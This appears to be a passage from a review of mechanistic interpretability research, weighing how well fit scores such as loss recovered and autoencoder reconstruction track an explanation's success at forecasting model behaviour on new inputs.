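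Simulation differs from the usual probe in both its method and the activations it uses. To compare the activations alone, we can compare the same kind of probe trained on the causal variable and on the background, which is everything outside it. On changed prompts, the probe on the causal variable did better in seven of ten cases. Two of the exceptions were nearly ties, but in the third, IOI prompts rewritten as a story and a question, the background probe scored 0.75 and the causal one 0.67. Some of simulation's advantage also came from running the extra interventions.

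### How far the two results conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found some heads that predicted a rule without helping to carry it out, which is evidence against this as a general claim. However, the two experiments addressed different questions, and most of their findings are compatible.

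Li and colleagues compared networks with different training histories. Training that leads a network to learn nesting may also tend to produce sign-matching heads, so the heads can indicate that a network uses the nesting rule without being the cause. Huang and colleagues compared prompts given to a single model with a fixed training history. To predict that model's errors, a feature has to vary with them from prompt to prompt. Features outside the mechanism may vary with the errors on familiar prompts but stop doing so when the wording changes.

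The bracket experiment used new strings, but the held-out networks came from the same population as the others, so whatever linked the heads to the rule probably still applied. Networks with a different architecture might have the heads without following the rule.

Both results imply that causing an output and predicting it are separate properties. A head can predict a rule without causing it. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

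The findings conflict more sharply over where to look for causes. Huang and colleagues locate their variables on familiar prompts, but the bracket experiment suggests that familiar data may not reveal which parts of the model will matter on new inputs. Counterfactual simulation reduces this risk by intervening with activations from each new prompt, but it still tests only the variable the researchers have already located. If the model switches to another mechanism and still answers correctly, the method may wrongly forecast an error.

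Researchers could compare the two types of head directly by training bracket networks with a new architecture and examining both types in them. In the original population, the two types were about equally good signs of the nesting rule. If causal features are more robust, violation-detecting heads should remain a good sign of the rule in the new networks, while sign-matching heads should become less reliable.

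### Is a successful predictor an explanation?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory has to do more than predict. Realists hold that terms such as "quark" refer to real things, and that science aims to describe them correctly. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, which a theory can do whether or not its terms refer to anything. Li and colleagues are instrumentalists about neural networks, and treat nested structure as part of a scientific model of a network's behaviour.

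Part of their case is practical. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know when it will fail, and a correlation can be enough to predict this. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, and a doctor could use that link without knowing how it arises.

They also argue that causal experiments are less conclusive than they seem. Editing a single gene can trigger a defence against tumours, so the cells that survive are disproportionately those in which that defence is faulty. Ablating an attention head can similarly disturb unrelated parts of a network. Even a clear causal result may fit several mechanisms, as Méloux and colleagues found. An instrumentalist can reasonably object to rejecting a good forecast for lack of a unique causal explanation when nobody can supply one.

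Realists can reply that a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Someone who took the barometer for the cause might try to prevent the storm by holding the needle still. Similarly, an engineer who believed that sign-matching heads carry out the nesting rule might strengthen those heads to make a bracket network more reliable, but would probably make it worse.

A realist can also argue that knowing the cause of a correlation helps us predict when it will fail. Anyone who knows that a barometer measures air pressure can see that it won't predict the weather in a pressurised aircraft cabin. Nobody knows why sign-matching heads accompany the nesting rule, so we can't predict in which networks the connection will break. The results of Huang and colleagues support this argument, because features chosen without regard to the mechanism usually lost more of their predictive value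 when the prompts changed than features chosen with it in mind.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two claims about a bracket network. The claim that it follows the nesting rule can be tested directly by its answers on new strings, while testing the claim that certain heads carry out the rule requires interventions. Li and colleagues say they aim to identify the algorithm, not the parts that implement it, so they can accept that the sign-matching heads don't carry out the rule. Their forecast still rests on a true explanation of the network's answers, which is the rule itself, and the heads are evidence for that explanation but not part of it.

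The head-based forecast doesn't identify the parts of the network that compute the output, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation. This matters little when choosing between two finished networks, but it matters a great deal if the forecast will be used on networks trained in a new way.

### Using the same circuit throughout a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looks for a sign of good generalisation that can be detected without interpreting attention heads. A model that uses a different method for every length of input will eventually run out of capacity, so Sun expects a model that generalises well to use the same circuit throughout a task.

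Sun ranks connections by importance, measured by how much ablating each one changes performance on one part of a task, such as adding two three-digit numbers. The rank correlation between two such rankings measures how similar the circuits are, and a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

Gemma-2-2b has more than 79,000 connections by this count. Sun compared its circuits for 64 kinds of sum, with one to eight digits in each number. Grouping circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families. Circuits for sums with the longer number first were generally in different families from those for sums with the longer number second.

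The order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, so Sun took the different circuits as a sign that the model hadn't learned this rule and expected its accuracy to differ between the two orders. Gemma got 70% of sums right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% with the order reversed.

However, in other entries in Sun's results, accuracy did not track the circuit family. The model used different families to add a one-digit number to an eight-digit one and to do the reverse, yet its accuracy was almost the same, at 69% and 71%. It used one family for sums of two numbers of equal length, but accuracy fell from 94% with two digits to 22% with eight. A model can therefore use similar circuits for short and long inputs and still fail on the longer ones.

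Stability isn't always desirable either. Sun gave another small model, phi-1.5, logical expressions to evaluate. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the result, but phi-1.5 used different circuits for the two forms and its performance fell by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the result, so different circuits are appropriate. A forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand which parts of a task should share a circuit, or any result can seem to fit.

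Sun measured the circuits and the accuracy on the same parts of each task, so the results are correlations, not forecasts of performance on unseen inputs. Measuring a connection's importance also requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. A stricter test would use circuits for numbers of up to six digits to forecast accuracy on seven- and eight-digit numbers, then compare that forecast with one made by extending the accuracy curve.

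### Will a correct solution survive changes to the problem?

A competition now under way tests such forecasts on much more capable models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for systems that solve difficult mathematical problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must forecast whether the model will also solve the changed versions.

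The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding typing errors and inserting irrelevant information. For each problem, mathematicians also write a program that calculates the answer, so the organisers can produce new versions without solving each one by hand. For a question about a triangle, the program takes the lengths of the sides as input. In the organisers' early examples, rephrasing one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such changes affect accuracy.

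The organisers call a solution fragile if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and they leave out ambiguous cases. They plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 240 forecasts in the test set.

They have tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using one model with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
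|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the last token of the problem | 58.4% ± 7.5 |
| Confidence while the model reasons | 69.2% ± 10.1 |

These are the best results among the classifiers they tried, and the probe was only slightly better than guessing. The ranking differs from several of Huang and colleagues' results on familiar prompts, where a probe beat confidence. But the olympiad models write long solutions, and a probe applied only to the problem can't use anything that happens while they reason. Neither method needs an account of how the model solves the problem.

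Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the competition's website, describes the goal as finding out which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is "faking it". The scoring is narrower than that goal because it depends only on whether the model's answers remain correct. Entrants may also use token probabilities and other measurements of behaviour, so a method could win without involving a mechanism.

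Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, so there are no final results yet. To judge a high score, we would need to compare it with an entry that writes its own variations of each problem, runs the model on them and counts the failures. The rules allow an hour of computation on eight GPUs per problem, which may be enough for a thorough behavioural test. Small differences between entries will also be weak evidence that one is better. With 240 independent forecasts, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the true margin is probably larger because the forecasts involve only 30 problems.

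## Comparisons of fit scores with predictive success

Computing a fit score takes far less work than scoring several hundred forecasts, but the evidence only partly supports ranking explanations by fit and skipping most of the forecasting. Explanations with very low fit scores tend to predict poorly. Among explanations that all score well, however, a higher score only weakly predicts better performance on unfamiliar inputs.

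### The study that would settle it

The ideal study would collect many explanations of one behaviour in one model, such as hand-built circuits, circuits found by automatic search, and deliberately damaged copies of both. It would score each explanation on its fit to the model's behaviour on familiar inputs and, separately, on its forecasts for new ones. The correlation between the two scores would directly measure how well fit predicts forecasting success.

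The forecast score should be the gain in accuracy over forecasts made without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of measure to test the reasons language models give for their own answers. An observer predicts a model's answer to a closely related question, with and without those reasons. The same design would work with descriptions of circuits.

The study would also need a lot of explanations. With 30 of them, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73. With 100, the interval is 0.34 to 0.63. Noise in either score would shrink the correlation:

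observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fit scores × reliability of forecast scores)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same explanations. If the true correlation between fit scores and predictive success is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.3, the observed correlation would be only about 0.43. A weak correlation could therefore result from testing too few forecasts per explanation. The explanations should also be of similar size, because a circuit that includes most of the network will score well on both measures without explaining much.

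No one appears to have published a study of how well fit scores track predictive success. The closest is a comparison that Huang and colleagues made in their work on forecasting a model's errors. They varied the location and number of the directions said to carry each causal variable. For each version, they compared interchange intervention accuracy, which is the fit score, with the AUROC for forecasting whether the model's answer would be right.

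Interchange intervention accuracy and predictive success rose together, and Huang and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. But once interchange intervention accuracy was close to 1, further increases did not improve the forecasts. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two representations have similar intervention scores, researchers should prefer the one that forecasts better.

Unlike the ideal study, this comparison uses scores from in-distribution prompts, and its forecasts concern whether an answer is correct, not what the answer is. The competing explanations of a task also share one algorithm and differ only in where they locate its variable. A badly chosen location lowers both scores. The result is good evidence that a fit score can detect a badly located variable, but it doesn't show that a fit score can rank different algorithms.

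### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower type of explanation on new inputs. To understand why an attention head attends where it does, researchers often reduce its keys and queries to a few dimensions and study those. This assumes that the discarded dimensions don't matter much. Friedman and colleagues tested the assumption by simplifying heads in three ways and comparing the simplified network's outputs with the original's.

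- **Singular vectors:** Find the directions that best capture the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, keep the first few, and discard the rest.
- **Clustering:** Sort the same keys and queries into groups, and replace each new one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention:** Give all of a head's attention to the position with the highest score. This method uses no data.

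The first networks were two-layer transformers that continued strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep in training. In "{[()]", only "{" is still open, so the next closing bracket has to be "}". The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position (the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones), and the second appeared to use that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

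The original networks predicted distant closing brackets perfectly on the kinds of string they were trained on. They were nearly perfect on strings with new patterns of opening and closing brackets, and right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the head in the second layer by reducing its keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four. On strings with familiar patterns, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly always right. Someone who trusted the four-dimensional account would therefore have expected the original network to fail on strings it handles well. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new patterns.

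One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It closely matched the original network on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the network's performance there. A close match on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore did not ensure a close match on another.

The errors suggest that the low-dimensional versions lost finer distinctions between depths. One of the strongest signals in the keys and queries is whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified head often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. The odd-even signal is nearly enough on familiar strings, but new ones require the finer distinctions. With eight dimensions, the simplified network still did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

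Keeping all 32 dimensions would reproduce the original exactly on every string, so in that case perfect fit does guarantee perfect predictions. But with four dimensions, agreement on familiar strings was already close to its maximum, so the score could hardly improve as researchers restored the dimensions that matter for new strings. Interchange intervention accuracy reached a similar ceiling in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

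Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on computer code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time using singular vectors. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005) for every number of dimensions they tried.

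The gap was largest when the network had to copy a word from earlier in the function or close a bracket, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Reducing one head, apparently an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. Its low score on Java was a useful warning, because the heads hardest to simplify on familiar code also tended to have larger gaps on unfamiliar code.

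Simplification caused no gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because other features of real code also indicate which bracket comes next. In a third task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into "TURN TURN TURN". Simplification caused no visible gap when the network had to combine the verb "jump" with other words for the first time, but it caused a small, consistent gap on examples longer than those in training.

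Using more varied data to choose the dimensions might reduce some of these gaps. But a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, even if the data include that feature and it matters for new inputs. The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps. The simplified heads in Chinchilla had a similar gap between the familiar labels A to D and random letters.

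### Reconstruction and usefulness in autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are easier to compare in large numbers. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 of them on two language models and scored them on eight measures, including loss recovered. Most of the other measures test practical usefulness, such as whether suppressing a few features removes gender bias from a profession classifier. An autoencoder can be useful for such edits without helping anyone predict a model's answer to a new prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence about input prediction.

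Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on other measures. The table compares designs at similar levels of sparsity, mostly using autoencoders with about 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka autoencoders learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, and ReLU autoencoders are the original design.

| Comparison | Loss recovered | Other results |
|---|---|---|
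| Matryoshka against BatchTopK | Slightly lower | Better at isolating concepts |
| Gated against p-annealing | Higher | Worse on feature absorption |
| 65,000 features against 4,000 | Higher | Easier to describe, but most designs separate concepts less well |
| ReLU against the other designs | Lowest | Worse on four other measures, but best on one at low sparsity |

Feature absorption comes closest to a test of prediction. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to represent words beginning with S but is inactive on an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific features activate on those words instead. A prediction based on the description "begins with S" would fail on these words. Matryoshka autoencoders had lower reconstruction scores but less absorption, so their features were probably more predictable despite the worse fit.

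An autoencoder can fit activations perfectly without being useful for prediction. In an extreme case, it would have a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It could then reconstruct every activation exactly with one active direction at a time, but each direction would apply to only one vector, so knowing about one would not help predict the model's behaviour on the next input.

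Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct equally well aren't necessarily equally useful. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained end to end, with the aim of preserving the model's final output, did notably worse on several SAEBench measures than others with comparable loss.

Some of these differences may come from the measures themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures and found serious faults in two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests removed 500 features at a time, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with true quality when the test removed many features.

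Both measures contributed to the favourable results for Matryoshka autoencoders, so those results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. The same applies to part of the evidence on end-to-end training. The criticism does not extend to the absorption results, because Chanin did not audit that measure.

Chanin's audit also supports fit scores in one respect, because reconstruction error distinguished autoencoders more clearly and consistently than any other measure. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores showed differences that Chanin could confidently separate from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The scores produced broadly similar rankings of very different autoencoders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of similar autoencoders were almost unrelated (0.08). Disagreement between reconstruction and usefulness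 is therefore convincing only when the difference in usefulness is large or repeated training runs confirm it.

### The right output from the wrong computation

A replacement for part of a network can also fit well because it has found another way to produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a small example at Anthropic. The network to explain takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each entry:

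output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse lists found this solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that responded to this particular list and produced the whole answer for it at once. The original network has no such feature and processes the list like any other.

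The extra feature appears because training rewards the transcoder for using few features at a time. The transcoder needs three active features to handle the repeated list without memorising it, but only one if it memorises the list. The ordinary features for those three places also changed so that they stayed inactive on the repeated list. Olah found that memorisation depended on both how much the list was repeated and how strongly training favoured sparsity.

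New inputs can expose the difference, as some invented weights show. Take lists of three numbers with no negative entries, so that the correct output is the same as the input. Suppose the replacement has one memorising feature, which adds its activation to all three outputs, and one ordinary feature for each entry:

memorising feature = ReLU(sum of the three entries − 2)

ordinary feature = ReLU(entry − average of the other two entries)

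| Input | Correct output | Replacement's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The replacement would perfectly fit training data that consisted only of the repeated list and lists with a single non-zero entry, but it fails on a weaker version of the list it memorised. The third row shows a subtler sign. Lowering the first entry lowers all three outputs, whereas each output in the original network depends only on its own entry.

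Olah used this last difference to look for a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, only the diagonal entries are non-zero, whereas the memorising feature makes the three outputs depend on one another's inputs. Adding a penalty for differences between the original's Jacobian and the replacement's removed the memorising feature in this example, although the remaining features were still slightly wrong. In effect, the penalty compares the replacement with the original on inputs very close to the training data as well as on the data themselves.

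Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it. The note shows that a transcoder can fit a network well while using a different computation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in language models. Olah also points out that a transcoder has to match the network's activations after every layer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the network's.

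That limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes a logical function in several steps, and a transcoder that replaces these steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The transcoder's explanation matches the network's behaviour but doesn't show how the network produces it. As with the XOR circuits, if the two agree on every combination of true and false inputs, only an intervention can reveal the difference. The difference doesn't affect output predictions as long as the inputs are limited to those combinations.

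### Cases sorted by fit and forecast

The table sorts some well-documented cases by fit and by the success of a forecast.

| Fit | Forecast | Case |
|---|---|---|
| High | Right | The bracket-averaging circuit reached its target loss, and a stray bracket and a long list caused the predicted errors |
| High | Right | The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, and repeating the recipient's name weakened the preference as predicted |
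| High | Wrong | The IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 96% on another test but reproduced only 15% of the model's errors |
| High | Wrong | The greater-than circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about wars but only 67.8% on lists of years |
| High | Wrong | Neuron descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8 failed on 36% of the strings they covered |
| Low | Right | No clear case |
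| Low | Wrong | The clock formula explained 75% of the variance in a pizza network, against 99% for its rival, and missed which sums were hard |

The IOI circuit appears on both sides because one explanation can predict behaviour well on some inputs and badly on others. A single score for its predictive power would depend on the mix of inputs tested. The last row is a weaker case than the others because the hard sums appeared only after the researchers restricted the network to one circle.

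The closest example of a poorly fitting description that led to a correct prediction is the edit that turned a swimming hole's water blue. The edit worked as predicted, and the logical descriptions used for such edits had low overlap scores on average, but we can't tell from the average how well this particular description fit.

These cases can't be used to estimate the missing correlation between fit scores and predictive success. Researchers seldom derive forecasts from an explanation that has already scored badly, so the table has few cases with low fit scores. Most of the wrong forecasts also come from studies designed to find failures.

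### Why a high score can go with bad forecasts

Averaging accounts for some of the failures, since a mean can hide rare errors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks faithfulness criteria into their parts and finds that most use a mean over many comparisons. Examining the worst divergences, as the search over a million pairs did, reveals these errors.

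A second cause is that researchers often calculate the score on inputs much like those they used to derive the explanation. Friedman and colleagues found nearly perfect agreement on new strings with familiar bracket patterns, so they had to hold out whole patterns and depths, not just some of the data, to reveal the problem. Any fit score that compares a circuit with the full model also tests the circuit's forecasts if researchers calculate it on such inputs and did not use those inputs to find the circuit.

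Backup components can have the same effect. Barez and colleagues note that parts outside a circuit may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust, even when the circuit captures the main mechanism. If such a part is inactive on familiar inputs, omitting it does not lower the fit score, however many of those inputs researchers test.

Finally, two mechanisms can fit equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* shows this with two networks rather than two explanations. The networks, small transformers that predict letters, had similar test losses of 1.24 and 1.40 but used different rules for copying earlier letters. Their losses were 0.99 and 0.73 on one kind of artificial text, and 0.73 and 6.42 on another. If one network were proposed as an explanation of the other, it would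 have looked reasonable when judged by average loss on ordinary text. Unlike an explanation that misses a backup component, such an explanation can be wrong about the main computation even though nothing seems to be missing.

### What fit scores are good for

Fit scores are still useful because a program can compute them on ordinary text, without people or hand-written test cases. SAEBench requires its evaluations to finish within one to two hours per autoencoder, which makes it practical to compare hundreds. Collecting human forecasts on the same scale would be very expensive. Researchers can also use a fit score to guide their search for a better explanation, as Redwood Research did with loss recovered when it revised its account of induction.

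Fit scores can also be compared across explanations, as long as researchers keep the data, the ablation and the averaging fixed. Forecasting tests are rarely comparable in this way, because each explanation suggests its own difficult inputs. Researchers can report loss recovered both for an explanation of how a model handles brackets and for one of how it handles names. But the predictions "the model will write one bracket too many" and "the model will prefer John" have no common scale until someone chooses one.

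The best argument for fit scores is that they can reject bad hypotheses. An explanation that can't reproduce a model's outputs on familiar inputs has failed an easy test of prediction, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on harder inputs. Karvonen and colleagues similarly call the balance of sparsity and reconstruction in autoencoders "necessary but not sufficient".

A low fit score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose that 20 of 100 explanations predict a model's behaviour well on new inputs. Of these, 19 pass a fit threshold, and so do 40 of the 80 that predict badly. An explanation that passes has a 32% chance of predicting well (19 out of 59), up from 20% before the fit test. One that fails has a chance of about 2% (1 out of 41). Researchers could safely discard the 41 that fail and test the other 59.

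A low fit score doesn't always justify rejecting an explanation. An unsuitable ablation can lower the score of a correct circuit, and unexplained variance may not matter, as with the 5% that the modular addition formula left out. A low score is also grounds for rejecting only the specific claim that was scored. A partial circuit with a poor score may still correctly imply that a certain phrase will mislead the model, even if it can't predict the model's other answers.

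### Where the 2026 framework puts prediction

Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic explanations on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They place loss recovered under completeness, which is how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. They place their comparison of people's forecasts with and without an explanation under human interpretability.

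This placement makes sense for explanations written for people, since a correct account that nobody can use will not improve anyone's forecasts. But it combines two questions: whether an explanation implies the right output on a new input, and whether a person can work out that implication. A program can often answer the first, for example by running a circuit in isolation or applying the carry rule for addition. If a person forecasts badly, this check would show whether the error came from the explanation or the reader.

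The placement may also affect what researchers measure. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are slow, expensive and subjective, so researchers with limited budgets will be tempted to leave them out. Under human interpretability, their recommended priorities for circuit research include descriptions of the circuit and the balance between sparsity and variance explained, but not forecasts. Their stability measures include rewording the input, but their example is whether an intervention has the same effect on each version, not whether the explanation predicts the output.

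The full framework does require both kinds of measurement. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, and comparing the method with simple baselines. Applying the completeness and prediction tests to several dozen explanations of one model would provide the data to calculate the missing correlation.
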